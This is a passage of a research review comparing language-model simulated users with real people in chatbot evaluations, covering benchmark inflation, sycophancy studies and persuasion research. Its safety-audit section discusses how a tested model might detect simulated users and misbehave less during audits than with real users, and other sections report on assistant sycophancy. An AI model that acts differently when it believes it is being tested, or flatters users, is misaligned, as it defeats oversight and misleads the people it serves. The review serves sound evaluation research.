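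Ratto's results suggest that demographic prompts are least accurate for some of the groups that bad advice could harm most, such as people with low incomes or no work. Interviews may help. In Park and colleagues' study, combining interviews with survey answers reduced the accuracy gap between income groups from 3.7 points to 2.6, which is no larger than the gap in how consistently people answered the same survey twice. But that result covers opinions and doesn't show that the simulation would make the same mistakes as a poor person under pressure.

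Persona fading matters most for harms that build up over time, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot. If the simulated user becomes more sensible with every message, a long conversation will look safer than it would be for a real person. Excess knowledge and lost variety also tend to hide harm, while caricatured personas exaggerate it. Researchers therefore can't treat a simulated vulnerable user as a best or worst case without comparing it with people who have the vulnerability.

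## How simulated users behave in conversation

Someone using a chatbot decides what to ask, how much to explain, whether to object to a bad answer and when to give up. Each choice affects what the chatbot does next, so a simulated user with realistic opinions can still distort an experiment by behaving unrealistically.

### The same tasks with people and simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison of simulated and human users. It uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer with requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent can look up and edit records but must follow company policy, and a program checks whether the final records are correct. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators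 played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with three human conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They summarized how closely each simulator resembled people in a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt
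- reaction to errors, such as complaining or trying another approach
- task outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people
- evaluation, meaning whether the simulator rates the agent as people do

Each of the first four scores is an average over specific behaviors. If a behavior has a value of M in the simulator and H in people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The outcome score is 100 minus the average gap in success rates, in percentage points, across five levels of task difficulty. The evaluation score is 100 minus the average difference in ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

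The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators did. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person only repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested what to do next.

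This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. These rates come from the automatic check, but participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The gap therefore shows that simulators inflate a benchmark score, but it is weaker evidence of how satisfied real customers would be.

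Simulated ratings were also inflated. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did. It also rated overall performance higher, by 18% of the scale, but judged task completion slightly more harshly than people did.

### Newer models and better prompts

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models were an exception, rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Assistant training is again a plausible cause, since it makes models thorough, orderly and polite, and therefore less like a typical customer.

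Zhou and colleagues then wrote a persona prompt based on their findings, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Share of user turns | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
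| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The prompt made the simulator less polite but too hesitant. The simulator also showed less emotion, even though the prompt included instructions to show frustration. The average gap in the agent's success rate grew from 18 points to 29. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

Small differences in the index don't mean much, because it gives rare behaviors as much weight as common ones. In the same experiment, clarifying questions rose from 0% of turns to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for people. By the formula, that increase raises the behavior's score from 0 to 89, though few conversations would look different.

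A researcher who cares about only one of the six parts may do better with a simulator that has a lower overall index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was 60.3, much lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but it was better for estimating the agent's success rates. With Claude, the success rates were about 8 points from those with people, which is as close as the groups of people were to one another. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap was 12 points.

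### Other conversations and other users

The politeness gap is even larger in open-ended conversations. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations between people and chatbots about planning trips, meals, gifts or learning a skill with 1,856 simulated ones. The paper's classifier labeled the user as polite in 99.8% of simulated conversations and 4.7% of human ones. Simulated users gave positive feedback and no criticism in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 96%, compared with 14%. The people talked to a wider range of chatbots than the simulated users did, but this could hardly explain such large differences.

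People also reported more false statements by the chatbot. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to people making more specific requests, such as for a weather forecast or a link to a course, which called for information the chatbot didn't have. However, the two rates are not strictly comparable, because people reported the false statements in their own conversations, while outside annotators checked the simulated ones.

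A simulator can match the average user and still miss many kinds of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had each simulator pursue the users' goals from 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model then described how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

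| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

In coding, even Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were rare among real users. Part of the measured gap between real and simulated users may come from the assistant, because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model. The ranking also differs from the customer-service results, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly, so a simulator that works well for one kind of conversation may not suit another.

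How well a simulator works also depends on whom it stands in for. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore about right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Among people over 55, the difference between the groups was 19 points, although the smaller group had only 22 participants.

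Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent never succeeded on them with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this gap is probably a selection effect. They chose those tasks because the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. Results also varied with the simulator. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

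### Customers who lose interest

Participants in the customer-service experiments were playing a part, so they had no real reason to change their minds about what they wanted. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real decisions, drawn from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find a partner for their adult child. The parents paid in 793 of these conversations.

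Chen took 374 of these conversations and, at up to three points in each, gave a simulator the conversation so far and the customer's profile and asked it for the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. For customers who never bought, it classified 25.1% of the real messages as resisting, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. It classified 21.9% of the real messages as considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated customer asked the price.

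The simulator also made sales pressure look more effective than it was. After a pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones suggested that the customer was considering a purchase. A sales agent trained on this simulator would probably learn to be too pushy.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested almost eliminated its average error, which went from +0.24 to −0.04 on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The instructed simulator still made non-buyers 0.10 points too interested, and it now made buyers 0.19 points too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other.

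That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the simulator can't know who will eventually buy. Even a perfect simulator, which gave the same replies in the same proportions as real customers with the same profile and conversation so far, would seem too interested compared with people who didn't buy and too reluctant compared with those who did. Those people's replies reflect intentions that the conversation hasn't yet revealed. A simple instruction mostly removed the original excess of interest, which was a flaw, but the remaining difference may not be one.

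The instruction may not help with the more worrying result about sales pressure, which Chen measured only without it. The study also covers only one service, and no person checked the language model's classifications.

### Models trained to write like users

If assistant training makes models poor users, one solution is to train a model to be a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model, UserLM, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. Given the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, UserLM learns to predict the user's next message or to end the conversation. It worked better when training started from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant.

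UserLM is much better than GPT-4o at staying in the user's role. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the larger UserLM, which has 8 billion parameters. UserLM was also far more reliable at recognizing when a real user would have ended the conversation, which GPT-4o rarely did.

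With UserLM as the user, a GPT-4o assistant's score on math and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate, but they didn't test the assistant with people on these tasks. UserLM also added requirements that weren't in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users add requirements too, but an assistant that follows an added requirement can fail a test written for the original task. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that a simulator is more realistic.

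Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that a model that copies people's wording can miss what they mean. It may learn that someone uses a lot of emojis but get their opinion backwards. HumanLM therefore also learns to infer the beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating behind a reply. During training, a language model scores these inferences against what the person wrote.

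HumanLM did better than the other methods its developers tried, but its replies scored only 13.2% on average for agreement with real ones, compared with about 10% for the model it started from. The score is low partly because even a real person wouldn't give exactly the same reply twice. In a separate test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was judged most similar by 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models.

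UserLM and HumanLM still behave differently from real users. In customer service, UserLM scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It used nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A version of HumanLM trained on Reddit users' opinions scored 46.9, the lowest of the 31 simulators, but Mehri and colleagues found it about as close to real coding users as the best general-purpose models.

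These models are small and don't always follow complicated instructions, which probably explains some of their failures. Their training data are also narrow. Reddit comments can teach a model how people give opinions, but not how they look for an order number while an agent waits. Fine-tuning on real messages can still help. In Suh and colleagues' writing study, the simulator trained this way produced a better assistant for real people.

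### What this means for safety tests

In an automated safety audit, one language model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior from the model being tested, and a third model often judges the conversation. This allows developers to test thousands of situations, but a clear and cooperative simulated user may never trigger the tested model's failures. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong order whenever a customer gives only a surname and "cancel it", a simulated customer who always supplies the order number will not reveal the problem.

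Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The user was the main source of failure in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones, while the agent was the main source in 24% and 49%, respectively. Many of the failures with people involved ambiguity or misunderstanding, which a good agent should be able to handle. A developer who fixed only the failures found in simulation would spend too little time on problems like these.

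Cooperative simulated users can also make an assistant look more dangerous than it is. If simulated customers give in to sales pressure more readily than real customers do, an audit will overstate how easily a pushy assistant persuades people. So cooperativeness can make an audit too lenient or too harsh, depending on which failure it tests for.

Using several simulators may bring simulated users closer to real ones. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence from real users fell from 0.246 to 0.226. That is still eight times the divergence between two groups of real users, so auditors also need some conversations with people.

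The tested model may also notice clues that its user is artificial. Naous and colleagues ran opening messages through a commercial detector of AI-written text. On average, it gave real users' messages a 90% chance of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM's messages and 0% to 3% for those from assistants prompted to act as users.

More natural wording may not be enough to disguise a simulated user. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on descriptions of users' behavior, without the messages themselves. It distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. But the classifier was trained specifically for this task, and it may have benefited from the real and simulated users having talked to different assistants. The results don't establish that a tested model detects the same clues or behaves differently because of them.

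If a model behaves differently with simulated users than with real ones, an audit could be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 91% of both real and simulated users correctly, it will misbehave in about 9% of conversations with real users but only 0.9% of audit conversations. This could happen without any attempt to deceive, for example if the model has learned to respond more carefully to the polite, complete requests that simulators tend to write.

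Auditors can reduce this problem by reversing Chen's method. They can give the tested model the beginning of a real conversation and examine only its next reply, so that a person wrote every user message. But this tests only one reply. If the assistant's harmful advice builds on a user's reaction to its previous reply, the auditor still needs someone to supply that reaction.

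## How simulated and real users respond to sycophancy and disagreement

Users can make an assistant more sycophantic through their ratings and through their messages, which affect what the assistant says next. A simulated user might rate replies much as people do but react differently when an assistant flatters or contradicts it.

### 530 people and their simulated twins

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared people and simulators on both. They invited back participants from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbots' answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four versions of Meta's Llama:

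- the standard assistant
- a version with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a version trained on everyone's 2023 ratings
- a personalized version, trained on the same ratings but with a learned adjustment for each participant

Participants talked to all four versions side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the versions each time.

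Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play a twin of each participant, using the person's demographics, values and stated preferences for how an AI should behave. In one condition, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four versions and ranked those.

Both kinds of twin came close to people's overall ranking. Kirk and colleagues gave each version a "worth", whose share of the total is the version's chance of coming first. The worths for people and twins had a correlation of 0.99 when the twins read people's conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. These correlations are less impressive because there were only four versions to compare. The twins that read people's conversations also reversed the top two, though people had barely distinguished between them.

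The twins were much worse at predicting how their own participant would rank the versions. Kirk and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of versions in two rankings. Four versions form six pairs. To get tau, subtract the number of pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order, then divide by six. If a person ranks the versions A, B, C, D and the twin ranks them B, A, C, D, five pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0.

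| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin with its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32% |
| Twin reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 69% |

The last row compares each person's ranking with the scores the same person gave the same conversations. This is a demanding standard for twins that held their own conversations, because a person who talked to the four versions again might also rank them differently. But these twins identified a person's favorite no better than if they had always guessed the personalized version, which was the most popular. They were right 32% of the time, and by a rough calculation from the published odds ratios, always guessing the personalized version would have been right about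 33% of the time.

Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever version came first. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first version best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people ranked each position best 23% to 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias largely canceled out in the overall ranking, but it still made individual predictions less accurate.

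### Similar tastes, different behavior

People and twins rewarded sycophancy to a similar degree. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the assistants' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and other traits. With length and the other traits held constant, the odds that a person ranked a conversation first rose 18% for each extra point of sycophancy. The increase was the same for twins reading people's conversations. It was about 32% for twins ranking their own conversations, but this difference is only just significant and disappears without controlling for length.

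This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o liked flattering answers much more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested heavy-handed flattery, whereas Kirk and colleagues studied the smaller differences that arise in ordinary conversations. GPT-4o may share people's mild preference for agreement but not their indifference to gushing praise. The scores are also uncertain. Kirk and colleagues checked that GPT-5.4 scored replies consistently when it repeated the task, but this doesn't show that people would call the same replies sycophantic.

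How much people prefer agreement also varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, 8.6 in votes on Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavored it. A simulator that matches one group of raters could therefore be badly wrong about another.

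The twins behaved quite unlike people in conversation. GPT-5.4 also scored the users' messages for sycophancy, such as praising the assistant or agreeing with it too readily. People averaged 1.18 out of 10, with 90% of them getting the lowest possible score, while twins averaged 3.41. The twins also tried harder to build a relationship with the assistant, scoring 4.43 against people's 2.22. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because its example conversation opened with a user asking the assistant about its favorite music.

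The assistants' replies to the twins scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy than their replies to people. Training on people's ratings had raised the assistants' sycophancy by 0.50 points, so replacing the people with GPT-4o changed the measured behavior almost as much as the training did. Some of the difference may come from the topics they discussed. The twins preferred safe policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and Israel–Palestine.

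### Does sycophancy escalate?

A user who praises an assistant might get a more flattering reply, which might draw more praise in return. Kirk and colleagues looked for this in conversations with at least three user messages, using only the two versions trained on people's ratings. GPT-5.4 scored every message separately. The researchers then fitted two *lagged regressions*, which predict one side's score from the other side's preceding message. With U for the user's score, M for the assistant's and t for the round of conversation, the main terms were:

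- U(t) = a + b × M(t − 1) + c × U(t − 1)
- M(t) = d + e × U(t) + f × M(t − 1)

In the first equation, b is how much more sycophantic the user's message tends to be for each extra point of sycophancy in the assistant's last reply. The c term accounts for how sycophantic the user already was. Without it, b would partly reflect that some users flatter throughout. In the second equation, e is the corresponding effect of the user's message on the assistant's reply.

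| Effect of one extra point of sycophancy | With people | With twins |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reply on the user's next message (b) | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's message on the assistant's reply (e) | +0.151 | −0.084 |

In conversations between people and the assistant, each side became slightly more sycophantic after the other did, but with twins, the assistant became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message. The reason isn't clear, but a message containing only thanks and praise may give the assistant little to agree with.

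Kirk and colleagues call the pattern with people mutually reinforcing, but it is weak. When a person's message is one point more sycophantic, the assistant's reply is 0.151 points higher on average, which predicts an increase of only 0.151 × 0.057, or about 0.009 points, in the person's next message. This adds almost nothing over the course of a normal conversation. The regressions also can't rule out another cause, such as a turn in the conversation that makes both sides friendlier. But they do show that a researcher using these twins to study escalation would get the direction of one of the two effects wrong.

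The assistant's behavior had even less effect on how much the twins tried to build a relationship. People became slightly friendlier when the assistant did, but the twins stayed about as friendly as in their previous message, whatever the assistant said.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say their simple persona prompt doesn't show the best that simulators can do. A later study tested newer models on a narrower question.

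### When users push back

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how users respond when an assistant openly disagrees with them. From WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Huang selected moments when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Huang then gave simulators the conversation up to that point and had them write the user's next message. A language model labeled real and simulated messages as pushback if they doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's own position.

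If people push back more after a challenge than after an endorsement, a good simulator should do so by the same amount. Huang's *stance gap* measures whether it does:

D = (simulated pushback after a challenge − simulated pushback after an endorsement) − (real pushback after a challenge − real pushback after an endorsement)

D measures effect fidelity, not level fidelity. A negative D means that the assistant's stance affects the simulator less than it affects real users.

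| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |

(Huang compared each simulator with the real users in the same conversations, about 1,800 for the GPT models and 200 for the Claude models, so the real rates differ slightly between rows.)

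Luna pushed back as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. The other simulators came closer to the real effect, but Sonnet and Opus pushed back more than twice as often as people did. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, had the most realistic rates, but there were too few conversations to distinguish its stance gap from Luna's or from zero.

Luna seems to have reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. Huang had a language model judge the assistant's position in each conversation and split the results by its judgments.

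| Pushback | Assistant judged correct | Assistant judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Luna, after a challenge | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Luna, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% |

When the assistant wrongly endorsed a user's claim, Luna, playing that user, often argued against the claim. In one conversation, the user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed with part of this. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

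The exact match between Luna's two overall rates is partly a coincidence, because it depends on how many of the positions were wrong. When the assistant was judged correct, Luna pushed back about 5 points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, compared with 12 points for real users.

Some sycophancy tests have a simulated user dispute the assistant's answers to see whether the assistant abandons correct ones under pressure. If the simulated user mostly objects to wrong answers, an assistant that gives in is often just correcting a mistake.

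### How far to trust the stance gap

Huang's main result depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said the assistant had misunderstood, often beginning "I meant", compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang didn't count these as pushback, but in about half of a small sample, the user was insisting in different words. Counting half of them would shrink the gap between Luna and real users from −12 points to about −5, and counting all of them would eliminate it. Luna's sensitivity to correctness remains under every definition Huang tried.

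The study also relied on language models for every label. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was one of the simulators and is related to Luna, labeled pushback. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of Claude Opus 5.5, but when Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabeled 100 conversations, Luna's stance gap was close to zero. Sol was also the main judge of correctness, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect according to Luna's own model family. When Opus judged correctness for about 150 challenges instead, both Luna and real users pushed back about twice as often against incorrect challenges as against correct ones (50% versus 25% for Luna, 27% versus 14% for real users). The difference between Luna and real users may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

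Huang also did not assign the assistant's stance at random. The challenges and endorsements came from different conversations about different topics, and the challenges were unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back.

Huang tried two ways of making Luna more realistic. Adding real users' replies from similar conversations to the prompt brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make it respond to the assistant's stance. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a 12-point difference between challenges and endorsements, compared with 10 points for real users in the same sample. But because Luna was told to produce the effect being tested, the improvement may only mean that it follows instructions. Luna also still disputed about half of the challenges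 it was likely to consider wrong.

Luna objected frequently, whereas the twins in Kirk and colleagues' study were agreeable and simulated users are generally polite. The models and prompts differed, and so did the situations. Huang looked only at moments when a user had taken a position and the assistant had responded to it. A simulator can be too argumentative at those moments and too agreeable in the rest of the conversation, so researchers can't infer how it handles disagreement from its average politeness.

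### What sycophancy does to people

Ratings and replies don't measure harm, and the best evidence on harm comes from people. The *Science* version of Cheng and colleagues' study, published in March 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

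| Effect of the sycophantic reply or chatbot | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, said to come from an AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

Participants in the live experiment were also 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed the effect on their judgment, although they trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI.

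The effects were much larger when people imagined someone else's conflict than when they discussed their own. The experiments differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason for caution about simulation in general. A participant who imagines being in the wrong, like any simulated user, has no history with the other person and nothing to lose by refusing to apologize.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologize. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng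 and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that the harm from flattery may be smaller when measured against neutral advice than against criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect over a longer period. They had 1,364 people use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot's users ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral one's (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using.

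People can prefer a sycophantic chatbot to a critical one without wanting as much flattery as possible. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in a standard test, so people may have had all the agreement they wanted.

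Users' responses also vary with the kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire for human and automated raters that separates excitement, which is associated with a positive view of the assistant, from obsequiousness, which isn't. A simulator that treats all flattery alike would miss this difference.

Simulated participants can fill in the same questionnaires, but even if their answers matched people's, they couldn't establish harm, because simulated participants have no friends to become dissatisfied with or relationships to repair. In *When AI Flatters Too Much* (Hu, 2026), simulated young adults judged a sycophantic assistant to be more trustworthy, but the sycophancy had no significant effect on their trust in it or their opinions. Hu treats the result as exploratory because no people took part.

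### Real and synthetic conversation histories

Simulating the user's history can also affect the results of a sycophancy test. Many assistants remember earlier conversations or keep a profile of the user, but people's conversations are private, so researchers often use synthetic ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic conversations with real ones. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, making an average of 90 requests each.

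Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, with a memory profile summarizing those conversations, or with unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT. The table shows how often three of the models were sycophantic without a history and how many percentage points each kind of history added.

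| | No history | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated conversations had nearly the same effect as the student's own, so most of the increase from real conversations probably had nothing to do with the student. Without the synthetic condition, that increase would have looked like an effect of personalization. Llama's results are less reliable because long histories often made it produce nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude many of them.

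Memory profiles had a much larger effect than real conversations on Gemini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4, profiles added 33 points, while real conversations added 2. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the increase. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

Profiles of invented people also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching synthetic profile just before the user's message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Long, impersonal text slightly reduced such agreement, unlike in Jain and colleagues' study, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues used analytical writing rather than conversation. The two studies used different tests, so the smaller increase doesn't show that invented profiles have less effect than real ones.

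Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely two models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations improved the match only when the model could infer the student's politics from them. Simulated users could exaggerate this effect, because they tend to reveal too much about themselves. Simulated twins averaged 3.62 on Kirk and colleagues' scale for repeating details from one's own profile, while people averaged 1.36.

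### Which results hold for both kinds of user

Both people and simulated users reward sycophancy with their approval, though people's preference for it is modest and depends on the setting. Training on real people's ratings also made Kirk and colleagues' assistants more sycophantic, as experiments with simulated approval would predict. This result supports the prediction that training on approval increases sycophancy, but not that it leads assistants to encourage dangerous behavior, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The effect of a user profile also seems to hold for both real and simulated users, probably because experiments only need to simulate the text the assistant reads, not a user's reaction to the answer.

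Results about how users react transfer much less well from simulated users to real ones. The GPT-4o twins flattered the assistant far more than people did, and they didn't reproduce the weak mutual escalation. Whether simulated users respond to disagreement as people do depends on the model that plays them, so one simulator's success may not apply to another.

For testing whether an assistant gives in to pressure, a fixed script may be more useful than a simulated user who decides when to object. Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged their assistants' answers to factual questions in favor of a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version was still accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the very sycophantic one 8.7%. Such a script ensures that every assistant faces this pressure, but it doesn't show how often real users would apply it and can't predict the effect on people.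 In the policy discussions, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often participants changed their opinions.

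## Whether simulated people change their minds as humans do

Testing a chatbot for manipulation with simulated users requires them to change their minds when people would, and to hold firm when people would.

### Measuring a change of mind

In most persuasion studies, participants rate how much they agree with a claim, see an argument or talk to a chatbot, and then rate the claim again. The shift is (rating after − rating before) × s, where s is 1 if the persuader argued for the claim and −1 if against it. A control group shows how much ratings move for other reasons, such as inattention.

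Anthropic used this method in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Its 3,832 participants wrote or rated arguments about 56 claims, on topics where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, shifted ratings about as much as people's arguments did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) later found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between human and AI persuaders, although results varied widely between studies.

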